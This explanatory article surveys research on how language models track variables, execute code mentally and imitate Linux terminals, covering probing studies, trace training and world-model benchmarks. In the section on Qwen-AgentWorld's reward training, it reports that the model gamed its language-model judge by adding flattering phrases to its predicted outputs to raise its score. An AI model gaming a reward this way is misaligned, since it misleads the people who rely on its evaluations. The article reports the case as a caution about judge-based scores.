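- A widely held conjecture, written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is true. Roughly, it states that a fixed number of parallel rounds of computation is not enough for some problems that a slowly growing number of rounds can solve.

*M²RNN* (2026) points out that the limit applies to transformers without chain of thought, which don't write out intermediate steps. It also notes that evaluating programs is at least as hard as following five objects. To follow three objects, a network only needs to keep two simple counts, so the limit doesn't cover longer versions of the example above.

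The five-ball problem can come up in a terminal session. Swapping two files takes three `mv` commands and a temporary name, so a user with five files could write out any list of swaps. But the limit applies to lists of unlimited length and doesn't rule out success on any particular list. The `while` loop that ChatGPT got wrong for Neal ran only four times, so the limit doesn't explain that error.

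In experiments, Merrill and colleagues found that transformers needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy as sequences got longer. A recurrent network, which updates a memory after every token, needed only one layer at every length tested. But the number of layers transformers needed also rose on an easier problem, which the theory doesn't rule out solving with a fixed number of layers. So transformers learn less in practice than the theory allows, and we can't predict from the theory alone where they will fail.

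### Python sessions with occasional prints

The models in these experiments received the correct order after every step, which ordinary text rarely provides. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues made the task more like real training text in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (February 2026). They generated interactive Python sessions in which commands shuffle the values of five variables and an occasional `print` reveals part of the result. The models learned only by predicting the next token.

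The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer with 0.6 billion parameters, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, the model quickly lost track as the prints went from one after every command to one after every four. When each command could rearrange all five variables, it did not learn the task.

They also trained three networks with 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 sessions of 8 to 64 commands, again with full rearrangements. One was a transformer and the other two were versions of a recurrent network called DeltaNet. The transformer failed to keep track of the variables, but one version of DeltaNet succeeded with all five random seeds. It still kept track in sessions of 128 commands with a print after every 16.

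A transformer of that size may still be able to do the task over 64 steps. Li and colleagues' Pythia models, with 160 million parameters, learned to follow rearrangements of five objects over about 100 steps, but they trained on some 900,000 sequences and were given the correct answer at every step. In the Python sessions, the transformer probably had too few examples and too little information about the variables to find a method that works.

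The difference between the two DeltaNets shows what a recurrent network needs for the task. Its memory is a block of numbers, and it can update two stored values x and y as follows:

New x = x − β(x − y) / 2  
New y = y + β(x − y) / 2

The network computes β for each token. If β is 2, the two values swap, and if it is 1, both become their average and the difference between them is lost. The version that failed could only use values up to 1, while the successful one could use values up to 2. In one of the successful version's layers, a single head set β to about 2 almost every time. Restricting β's range for that head sharply reduced accuracy, but restricting it for any other head in the layer made no difference.

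In these sessions, the text shows every rearrangement, but Siems and colleagues point out that real code often hides some of what happens. After `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, the text doesn't show whether the swap took place, so a model can only treat both orders as equally likely until a later `print` reveals the order. Code also reads files the model has never seen and gets answers from other computers. A terminal transcript doesn't show which files were on the machine at the start.

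This is difficult for recurrent networks like DeltaNet too. After a `print`, a model should drop the possibilities that the output has ruled out and scale up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1 again. DeltaNet's update can't do this scaling. In an example from the paper, the numbers for the remaining possibilities halve every round, so after 30 rounds they are about a billionth of their original size, and they will eventually be lost to rounding. The paper argues this point mathematically, and its experiments covered only sessions in which every change is visible.

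Recurrent networks have another weakness, which is that their fixed-size memory can't hold a long text exactly. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on three kinds of code puzzle. In one, variables change repeatedly and the model must give a final value. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of updates grew, while the recurrent network stayed nearly perfect. In another, the model must look up one entry in a list, and the recurrent network got worse as the list grew. A hybrid with both kinds of layer solved both, as well as a third puzzle in which the model must follow a variable and then use its value to look up an entry. An imitation terminal needs both abilities. To answer `cat b.txt` after several renamings, it has to work out which file now has that name and then reproduce its contents exactly.

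The same researchers built a hybrid language model with 7 billion parameters by replacing three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an existing design. The hybrid reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 with 49% less training text. On programming tests, it scored lower than Olmo 3 after pretraining (17.1 against 19.6) and slightly higher after a further stage of training (32.9 against 32.1). Being better at following variables evidently doesn't directly make a model better at writing programs.

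### Linking names to values in small and large models

Before a model can update a variable, it has to link the variable's name to its value. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, September 2026) looked for such links in Pythia models of five sizes. Each prompt lists six names, each paired with a task, then adds some unrelated words and asks for one person's task. The pairs are random, so a model can't know them from its training data. The researchers used a linear probe to try to read the right task from the activations in a middle layer at the end of the prompt. Random guessing among the six tasks would be right 17% of the time.

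The probe's accuracy rose over the course of training for the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, ending between 65% and 71%. For the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it showed no clear trend and ended close to 17% or below.

This is some of the best evidence in this area for a difference between small and large models, since the Pythia models all trained on about the same amount of text. Depth can't be the reason, because the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. But the results include only one training run per size and no sizes between these two, so they can't show how abrupt the change is.

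The probe also reads only one layer and detects only linearly encoded information. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT missed most of the board for a similar reason. Small Pythia models can learn related skills. In all ten training runs, the 160-million-parameter model learned to repeat a string, and fine-tuning taught a model of that size to follow five objects. The new result is therefore about what small models learn from ordinary text, which may be much less than a network of that size can represent.

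The larger models often gave the wrong answer even when the probe found the right one. In one set of tests, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 32% of the time. When the researchers shifted its activations towards the answer the probe had read, this rose to 75%. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why such results don't establish that the model fails to pass the answer on to its output. The output is a list of scores for all possible answers, and these scores can carry information about the right answer even when another answer scores highest. They trained one classifier on the final activations and another on the scores. On the questions the fully trained model had got wrong, they detected no advantage for the classifier trained on activations over the one trained on scores.

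The exact percentages depend heavily on the test. A second, separately written implementation measured the probe's accuracy on the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model at 97% and the model's own accuracy at 61%. The paper also reports gaps in its records. Its results for a second family, OLMo-2, come from summary tables, and the program that produced them is missing, so nobody can check how the researchers chose the layers. Some of the newer data and code are not yet public. For now, the contrast between small and large models is a finding about Pythia only.

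### Values that a program computes

The right answer in those prompts is written next to the name, but a program's text may never state the current value of a variable as the program runs. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this with four code models and real Python functions, using the values the variables had when the functions ran.

The probes did 2.8 to 3.7 times as well as choosing at random from ten possible values. But many of the right values also appear in the prompt, and choosing at random among the values there would be right about 31% of the time. The probes did only 0.9 to 1.2 times as well as that, so they may have detected only which numbers appear in the prompt.

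This doesn't show that the models fail to track variables, because the four models gave the right value themselves in 70% to 75% of cases and so had some way of getting it. The tests were designed to find information that a model has but doesn't use, so they concentrated on its errors, where it is most likely to have lost track. Strong models also make few errors to study. On one benchmark, each model gave only 7 to 12 wrong answers, but the researchers had decided beforehand that they needed at least 40.

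Two other tests by the same researchers gave mixed results. In stories about objects in boxes, probes identified an object's starting location with 54% to 87% accuracy, but its final location with at most 29%. This is consistent with the models storing the text and working out the consequences only when needed, as ChatGPT seemed to do with Neal's files. But in generated Python programs that require following one variable, probes on six models recovered the right value far more often than chance, even when the models answered wrongly. The models' own output scores were at least as informative as the probes.

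A model may also compute the right answer too late to use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, tested 16 models on short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. For each layer, they trained a probe to read the answer from the activations. They also copied those activations into a prompt without the code and ran the remaining layers. If the model then gave the right digit, the activations already held the answer in a form those layers could use.

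In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe found the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, which is 38% of the model's depth. Part of this gap could be due to chance, since a probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes guess correctly in an earlier layer. But the main findings held when the researchers required the probe to be right in two or three consecutive layers. The gap suggests that a model can't use all its layers to follow a program, because it needs some to turn the result into an answer.

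The researchers also compared programs containing a loop with programs that spell out the same steps line by line. The answer became readable at about the same depth in both versions, and the difference between them arose only after that. So a model can process two programs differently even when they do the same thing.

Models represent a variable's role in a program more clearly than its exact value. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise roles in real code, such as adding up a total or keeping the largest value so far. The probes beat classifiers that used only the variable's name or the surrounding text. When the researchers edited a program so that a variable lost its role, the probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of cases, compared with 75% for the text classifier. But steering the models towards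 a role while they wrote code often made the code wrong, so the probes are better evidence of what a model encodes than of how it programs. Recognising that a variable keeps the largest value is also easier than working out that value after 50 passes through a loop.

### Training on execution traces

Ordinary code seldom shows what its variables contain at each line. Developers can add that information by running programs and recording every step, which produces an execution trace.

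*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of neural networks that execute programs back to work such as Zaremba and Sutskever's in 2014, which used small synthetic programs. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write down the lines that run in a Python function and the values computed along the way. This "scratchpad" worked better than predicting the function's output directly, as one would expect from the example with four swaps.

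Many researchers now measure this skill with CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A model must predict what a function returns for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. In 2025, Meta released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on traces from more than 120 million Python functions. In the name, "world model" means a model trained to predict how an environment responds, whatever its internal mechanism.

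*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a Meta experiment with 8-billion-parameter models. Adding Python traces to the training raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output questions, which test whether a model can predict what a short function returns, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The traces did not improve program repair. After later fine-tuning, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 18.4% with traces and 18.6% without.

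Beck and colleagues went on to train what they call neural debuggers. A programmer using a debugger can run a program one line at a time or jump ahead to a chosen line, and a neural debugger predicts what the variables will contain at that point. These are its scores on CRUXEval when it jumps straight to the answer:

| Model | Training on debugger data | Output, return line given | Output, return line not given | Input |
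|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, from scratch | 50 billion tokens | 44.9% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| 1.8 billion parameters, from scratch | 150 billion tokens | 57.7% | 48.0% | 53.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned from Code World Model | 50 billion tokens | 83.2% | 77.9% | 66.5% |

The larger model does much better, but it had also trained on ordinary text, code and traces before the debugger data, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from size. Tripling the small model's training data closed about a third of the gap on output questions. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can do this task, since a fairly small one predicted more than half the outputs correctly after enough suitable training.

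Both model sizes reliably predicted which line would run next, and made most of their mistakes in the values of variables. Accuracy improved when the prompt revealed part of a run, which left the model fewer steps to skip. It fell as the number of skipped steps grew, and fell faster for the smaller model.

### Scores with and without written reasoning

Most CRUXEval functions are short, so good scores don't show that a model can follow a program through a long run. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, published in October 2026, tests this with 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems. Each case has four questions. In two of them, the model predicts what the program prints, once for an input that leads to a short run and once for an input that leads to a longer one. In the other two, it predicts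 the values of several variables during the longer run, once in the middle of a loop and once just after the loop ends.

None of the models could run code. The researchers tested three of them both with high reasoning effort, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, and with reasoning turned off or down to the minimum. The percentages are correct answers among completed responses:

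| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
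| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Models track variables much more accurately when they write out their reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never gave the right values. Qwen did no worse on long runs than on short ones, which suggests that many of its correct outputs were easy to guess or didn't depend on following the program. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score without high reasoning, 46.2%, but it may still have reasoned a little, because OpenAI's lowest option was "minimal".

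A right output doesn't prove that the model followed the run, even when the model reasons before answering. For example, one program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates two counts and a running total for each character. The input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times, and the program prints 251,502. A model could work through the first few repetitions, notice that the totals after each are 2, 6, 12 and 20, and find the formula n(n + 1). It could then calculate 501 × 502 without following the remaining passes. This is a sensible method that a person might also use. But if someone asks for the variables after 501 passes, the formula alone doesn't give the total, 63,250, because the loop is then in the middle of a repetition.

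The questions about variables may be harder for other reasons as well. A model has to get several values right to score a point and present them in a fixed format. The longer inputs can also contain larger numbers and send the program down different branches. In 2,397 paired comparisons on the same Python programs, 528 pairs had a right answer for the shorter input and a wrong one for the longer input, while 147 had the reverse. After adjusting for the type of question and other differences, the researchers found no evidence that having more total state to follow over a run led to more errors. So these scores don't establish that models fail because they lose track of variables.

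Models still get almost every question about some programs wrong when they can't run them. Thirty of the cases use a routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best model answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, all of them about the printed output, and every other setting scored zero.

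## Models trained to imitate a terminal, 2025 and 2026

To measure how well a model imitates a terminal, researchers need a large set of commands and a record of what a real machine printed for each. By 2025, some were collecting these records automatically and using them to train models as well as test them. One practical reason was that a model that only predicts output can run a honeypot without letting an attacker execute anything. Another was that it can give AI agents (programs in which a language model types the commands) a place to practise.

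### Small models that know one machine

In November 2026, Ragsdale and Boppana reported how well their five small shell models had learned to imitate a single virtual machine from a million of its commands and outputs. The researchers gave the models 1,000 test commands and compared their answers with the real ones:

Similarity = 1 − (characters to add, delete or replace) / (characters in the longer text)

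The five models averaged 0.789. GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.488, and Cowrie, a honeypot program with hand-written responses, scored 0.354. GPT-4o-mini had a description of the machine in its prompt, and Cowrie had a copy of the machine's visible files, but neither was trained on the machine's outputs. The comparison therefore shows how much training on a million examples from one machine helps, but it doesn't show that small models imitate terminals better than large ones.

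The individual scores do not follow size:

| Model | Parameters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-small | 60 million | 0.791 |
| CodeT5-base | 220 million | 0.823 |
| ByT5-small | 300 million | 0.775 |
| ByT5-base | 580 million | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 600 million | 0.775 |

Within each of the two families, the larger model did slightly better. But the best of the five has 220 million parameters, and the largest tied for last. CodeT5's developers had pretrained it on program code, which may have mattered more than a few hundred million extra parameters.

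### What the template leaves out

An output can score well even if the value the command was run to find is wrong. The command `stat --printf="size=%s\n" ./a.txt` prints the size of a file after the text `size=`. In an example from Ragsdale and Boppana, the real machine prints `size=128` and a line break. If a model printed `size=4096` and a line break, correcting its ten-character output would take four edits, so it would score 0.6, even though it could have copied everything it got right from the command.

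The researchers therefore split each output into a template, which stays the same across machines, and gaps, which vary. Here the template is `size=` and the line break, and the gap is 128. To find the templates, they collected 18.7 million outputs from virtual machines with 25 different file systems. They grouped the outputs by command type and by whether the command succeeded, then kept only the text that every output in a group shared. None of these outputs came from the machine that the models had to imitate.

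When the researchers supplied the best available template and scored only the gaps, similarity fell as the gaps got longer:

| Characters in the gaps | Similarity of the gaps alone |
|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 0.860 |
| 17 to 64 | 0.774 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.699 |
| 257 or more | 0.510 |

Because the score is a proportion, length alone would not lower it if every character were equally easy to predict. Long gaps probably contain more details specific to the machine, such as lists of files. The overall score can be high even when the gaps are harder to predict. Outputs whose template covered 25% to 50% of the text had a similarity of 0.909 overall and 0.865 in the gaps. When the template covered more than 75%, the overall similarity rose to 0.949, but similarity in the gaps fell to 0.797.

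Templates also help explain GPT-4o-mini's low score. On outputs made up entirely of fixed text, it scored only 0.309, while the trained models scored 0.799 when they wrote the whole output themselves. A model still has to know whether the command succeeds, but the text for each outcome is the same everywhere. So GPT-4o-mini's main weakness on these commands was probably the exact wording, which training on recorded outputs teaches most directly.

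Ragsdale and Boppana also used the templates to help the model. A separate program chose one for each command, and the model filled in the gaps. This raised the average only from 0.789 to 0.808, or to 0.824 when the best template was used every time. For outputs with more than 256 characters of gap text, the templates made the results slightly worse.

The prompt for each test command included no earlier commands. The model's input did not include the size of a.txt, so the model had to guess it or have learned it during training. The test therefore did not measure whether a model can track files that a user creates during a session, which ChatGPT partly did for Neal.

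### Predicting what a command changes

A command's effect on the machine can matter more than what it prints. Deleting a file, for example, usually prints nothing. For *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) ran commands for 86 Linux programs and recorded the output, the exit status and every change to the files and settings. They then trained a CodeT5 model with 220 million parameters to predict all three, and tested it on 357 commands that attackers had typed into honeypots.

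| System | Exactly right | Similarity of output | Overlap of predicted and real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 16.5% | 0.345 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 17.1% | 0.582 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 24.7% | 0.593 | 0.570 |
| CodeT5, 100,000 examples | 35.3% | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| CodeT5, 500,000 examples | 45.7% | 0.735 | 0.578 |

An output could count as "exactly right" even if its numbers were wrong, because the researchers replaced each number with a placeholder before comparing outputs. For example, `size=128` and `size=4096` would count as the same answer. The researchers did this because many numbers differ from one run to the next, but it removes some of the hardest gaps from the test.

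Training on five times as many examples greatly improved the model's output but not its predictions of changes. GPT-4.1-mini, which had no special training, predicted changes almost as well. So the small model seems to have learned more from the extra data about what Linux prints than about what commands do.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The researchers generated their best training commands from grammars based on each program's manual, so that the arguments made sense. On all three measures, a model trained on 100,000 of these commands beat one trained on 500,000 commands with random arguments. Random arguments mostly produce error messages, and many have no effect. In `uname -a -s -r`, for instance, `-a` already requests everything the other two would print. When the researchers kept only commands in which most arguments had an effect, the overlap score rose from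 0.578 to 0.631.

They also reset the virtual machine to its starting state after every command, so the model learned to predict a change but never had to account for one it had predicted earlier.

### Qwen-AgentWorld and whole sessions

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models on whole sessions. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models and wanted a simulator in which AI agents could practise. Qwen-AgentWorld, released in June 2026, imitates seven environments: the terminal, tools for editing software, web search, a protocol for calling other programs, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. It works only with text, so it describes a phone's screen as a list of elements.

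In the terminal, the prompt describes the starting machine, including its operating system, installed programs, free disk space and current directory. Then come the session so far and the next keystrokes, and the model predicts what the screen will show:

Predicted output = f(starting machine, earlier commands and outputs, new command)

The researchers call this a language world model, using the term in the same sense as Meta's Code World Model.

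They started from two existing models, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and trained each in three stages:

1. The model continued its pretraining on recorded sessions, along with texts on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity. Its task was still to predict the next token.
2. It trained on 7,094 examples in which written reasoning precedes the predicted output, 1,580 of them from the terminal. A general-purpose model had written three versions of each, and a judge had picked the best. This stage also used next-token prediction.
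3. It predicted outputs and received rewards for good ones. The examples came from a pool of about 92,000, more than a third of them from the terminal.

During the first stage, the researchers counted only 5% of an output's tokens towards the loss if the output repeated most words of the command and added little new. A simple copying rule already predicts such text well, so a model can learn little from it about how the environment behaves.

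In the third stage, 90% of the reward came from a judge, another language model that compared the prediction with the real output, and 10% came from programs that checked whether particular results were correct. The model soon learned to cheat by adding praise to its predicted outputs, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score. The checking programs and stricter instructions to the judge reduced the problem, but it is still a reason to be cautious about any score that comes from a judge.

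### Which details have to match

To test the models, Zuo and colleagues built AgentWorldBench from sessions in real environments. In the terminal sessions, Claude models worked on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of AI agents. The benchmark includes 354 moments from 76 of these sessions. At each moment, the simulator receives the real session up to that point and predicts the next output.

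GPT-5.2 compares the predicted output with the real one and gives the prediction 1 to 5 points each for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The researchers rescale the average to a maximum of 100, so a score of 55 does not mean that 55% of the outputs were right.

No simulator could match a real screen in every detail, so the judge applies different standards to different content:

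| Content | Example | What the judge requires |
|---|---|---|
| Results that the session determines | Text that the user wrote to a file and now prints | An exact match |
| Content that was already on the machine | The installed version of a compiler | A plausible value in the right format |
| Details that change with every run | The time, or a process number | A valid value in the right format |

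Under these rules, a model printing notes.txt must reproduce the phrase "violet anvils hum at 41" exactly, but it may invent the file's save time. This tests tracking better than plain similarity, which penalizes both errors equally, but the final score still averages the exact matches with points for format and realism.

The choice of judge affected the size of the scores but hardly changed the ranking. When the researchers compared GPT-5.2 with two other judges, the rankings of the models correlated at 0.92 to 0.99. All three judges scored the simulators lowest on factual accuracy and highest on format and consistency. Ragsdale and Boppana's small models were also better at reproducing the format of an output than its variable contents. Part of the weakness in factual accuracy is unavoidable, because a simulated search engine, for example, has no access to the current contents of real websites.

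### Size and special training compared

These are the terminal scores of the two Qwen models before and after all three stages:

| Parameters | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 46.1 | 54.0 | 7.8 |
| 397 billion | 55.3 | 57.7 | 2.4 |

Before the special training, the larger model, with eleven times the parameters, scored 9.2 points higher than the smaller one. The training raised the smaller model's score by 7.8 points, nearly the size of that lead. Afterward, the gap between the models was only 3.8 points.

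The best terminal score in this comparison, 59.2, came from Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 53.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.5. Claude models had generated the commands in the test sessions, which might have made those sessions slightly easier for another Claude model to follow. Even so, a model can imitate a terminal about as well as the best simulator without being trained as one. But developers now train general-purpose models to work in terminals, so these models have probably been trained on far more shell sessions than ChatGPT had been in 2022.

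The table does not show that larger models have an ability smaller ones lack. The 35-billion-parameter model already scored 46.1 before the special training, and two sizes are too few to show whether scores jump as models grow. Both models are far larger than those that can copy a string or learn Othello. Because the score includes points for format, a model could get a good part of it without following the session.

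### What the rewards added

The gains of 7.8 and 2.4 points came from two stages of next-token prediction and one stage of training with rewards. To test rewards alone, Zuo and colleagues used another version of the 35-billion-parameter model, which had general instruction training but no training as a simulator. They rewarded it only for predicting terminal output. Within 100 training steps, its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0.

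Scores also rose in the three other environments they tested, although the model had not trained on them:

| Environment | Before | After terminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software tools | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to other programs | 53.5 | 58.5 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model learned something general about how environments respond to actions. They may be right, but other explanations also fit. The improvement in the other environments began within the first ten steps, which is very little time to learn how software behaves. The rewards may instead have taught the model to reason more carefully, or to write outputs in a form that the judge scores highly, which would help on the benchmark because it uses the same five criteria as the reward. As with fine-tuning on other benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether the training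 created a new ability or brought out an existing one.

This version of the model began 13 points below the released Qwen3.5 model of the same size, which had not trained as a simulator either. In the terminal, the rewards therefore raised it only to about the released model's level. On software tools, it finished 16 points above the released model, so the rewards did more than make up for a poor start.

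Learning to predict a terminal also made a model better at using one. After one such model was trained with rewards to simulate a terminal, it solved 39.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 33.3%, although it had practised only single predictions. When it stated in its reasoning what it expected a command to do, it was right 78% of the time, up from 70%.

In one task, both versions had to fix a mail server that rejected messages to a mailing list. The untrained version predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the routes until time ran out. The trained version correctly predicted that the check comes first and added the list's addresses to the table of valid recipients. The researchers selected this single example, but it illustrates how a better prediction can lead to a better command.

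### What next-token prediction added

The strongest evidence for what next-token prediction can add comes from a narrower task. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters on 497,056 runs of machine-learning programs, without using rewards. The model reads a program, a list of installed software, a summary of the data and a time limit, then predicts the terminal output, which may be a training log, a final score or an error message.

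On 1,700 new programs, a judge found that the model's output agreed with the real output 77.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the better of two much larger models given only a prompt, reached 41.1%. Copying the recorded output of the most similar program in the training data was right only 28.0% of the time. One changed line can cause a completely different error, so recall of similar programs can't explain the result.

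The model still depended heavily on familiar material. All the new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training programs and used the same data. On three tasks left out of training, the model's accuracy fell to 53.3%, and its lead over DeepSeek, which scored 42.1%, shrank from 37 percentage points to 11.

The model predicted every syntax error in the test, because such errors are visible in the code. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, which depends on the size of the data and the speed of the machine. Ko and colleagues tested complete programs one at a time, so these results, like those of the small shell models, don't show whether a model can remember earlier commands.

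Next-token prediction can also help a model that learns mainly from rewards. Zuo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks in a terminal. The agents' results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 roughly doubled when they also had to predict the terminal's output token by token.

### Outputs worked out in writing

Unlike ChatGPT in Degrave's session, Qwen-AgentWorld reasons in writing before it predicts an output. The researchers let the other models on AgentWorldBench do the same where possible. Written reasoning makes a long series of changes much easier to follow, as variables do in running code.

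In one session, the largest Qwen-AgentWorld model saw the text of a file and, several commands later, had to predict the output of `wc -c`, which counts bytes. It counted character by character, including the invisible line breaks, and got the correct number, 53. ChatGPT, which had to answer at once, had told Neal that a nine-byte file contained ten bytes.

Another prediction took six steps. The command was `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`, which requests data from a server on the same machine and passes it to a program that formats it. The model reasoned as follows:

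1. Node.js, which the server needs, is not installed.
2. The server therefore never started.
3. Nothing is listening on port 3000.
4. The request fails, and the option `-s` suppresses the error message.
5. The formatting program receives no text.
6. It reports that it cannot read the data, with a specific Python error.

This command usually outputs neatly formatted data, so a model that relied on common patterns would probably get it wrong. To answer correctly, the model had to work out what would happen with a program missing.

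The researchers took these examples from selected sessions, so they show what the model can do but not how often. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete account of its computation, as Claude's description of its own addition showed. But when a model counts 53 characters one by one in its text, at least part of the record it needs is in the readable transcript, not only in its activations.

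### Prompted models with recorded sessions

By October 2026, newer general-purpose models had caught up with the specialized simulators on AgentWorldBench's terminal sessions. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the newer models with the benchmark's usual prompt and judge. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60.7, above both the largest Qwen-AgentWorld model and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.8.

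The researchers then tried to improve these results without training either model. They recorded 20 terminal sessions by another agent and had GPT-5.6 Sol turn them into a handbook with rules, examples and a list of things to keep track of. They also gave each simulator an explicit record of the current session. In their example, an agent deletes report.txt and later tries to print it. The deletion produces no informative output, so the simulator must record that the file is gone so that it can return an error later.

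| What the simulator had | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 55.8 | 60.7 |
| Handbook in the prompt | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Explicit record, no handbook | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| Handbook and explicit record | 65.4 | 64.1 |

With both aids, GPT-5.6 Sol gained nearly ten points, more than the smaller Qwen model gained from three stages of training. DeepSeek did best with the handbook alone. The improvement remained on the 312 test moments from tasks that were not in the 20 sessions, which suggests that the handbook did not help only by describing tasks that also appear in the benchmark. In the last two rows, the simulator had the explicit record and could also look things up in several steps before it answered, so the record may not account for all of the difference.

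A record kept outside the model lets it use a hidden change in later predictions, even if it would not have represented that change internally. GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.3-point gain without the handbook suggests that it did not always track the session well from the transcript alone.

### Simulated success and real failure

AgentWorldBench starts each prediction from the real session, so the simulator's earlier errors don't carry over. In actual use, a simulator has to continue from its own outputs, including the wrong ones. Long and colleagues tested this with ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent types commands to find and move household objects. An agent played 100 tasks in the simulation, and the researchers then repeated its commands in the real game.

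With an ordinary prompted simulator, the agent succeeded in 97% of the simulated tasks, but its commands worked in only 3% of the real tasks. In one case, the agent typed `put`, which the game does not accept. The simulator reported that the object was in place and stayed consistent with this mistake for the rest of the game. With the handbook and the explicit record, the simulated success rate fell to 88%, but 85% of the command sequences worked in the real game.

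The prompted simulator kept track of what had happened but had the rules of the game wrong, so it consistently described a situation that could not exist. If LangChain's copy of Degrave's commands is accurate, ChatGPT made a similar mistake when it accepted a script that lacked a closing quotation mark. A transcript can therefore be consistent throughout and still imitate the machine poorly.

### Changes that no command mentions

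*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, in which an answer counts only if the whole result is right. The test's 1,632 problems cover program code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Some involve shell commands, but there is no separate score for the terminal. The researchers got the correct answers by running each action in real software or in a simulator whose rules they had written.

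GPT-6 Astra came first among 20 models with 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. The 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen-AgentWorld came fifteenth with 14.5%, even though it was specially trained as a simulator. Saban and colleagues did not test the model it was made from, so that training may still have helped. All 20 models failed the same 631 problems.

Success depended strongly on how far the effects of an action spread:

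| What the last action changes | Average success of the 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% |
| One thing that it names | 27.1% |
| Several things that it names | 27.5% |
| At least one thing that it does not name | 5.1% |

Renaming a directory full of files in a terminal belongs in the last row. However, almost all the problems in this row are long audits that require many values, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. The p^N effect could therefore account for much of the drop. Problem type also confounds the comparison by distance. Success fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the deciding event was more than 40 steps back, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared problems of the same type, so the results do not show that models forget with distance.

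In one audit, a system approves requests by a weighted vote. The first step gives formulas for calculating the weights from a number that belongs to each resource. Over the next 720 steps, the session sets or changes this number 49 times but never prints it. For the first request, GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89, and approved the request. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and refused it. Grok applied the formulas correctly to 262, so its only error was in tracking the number. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of the 76 audits of this kind.
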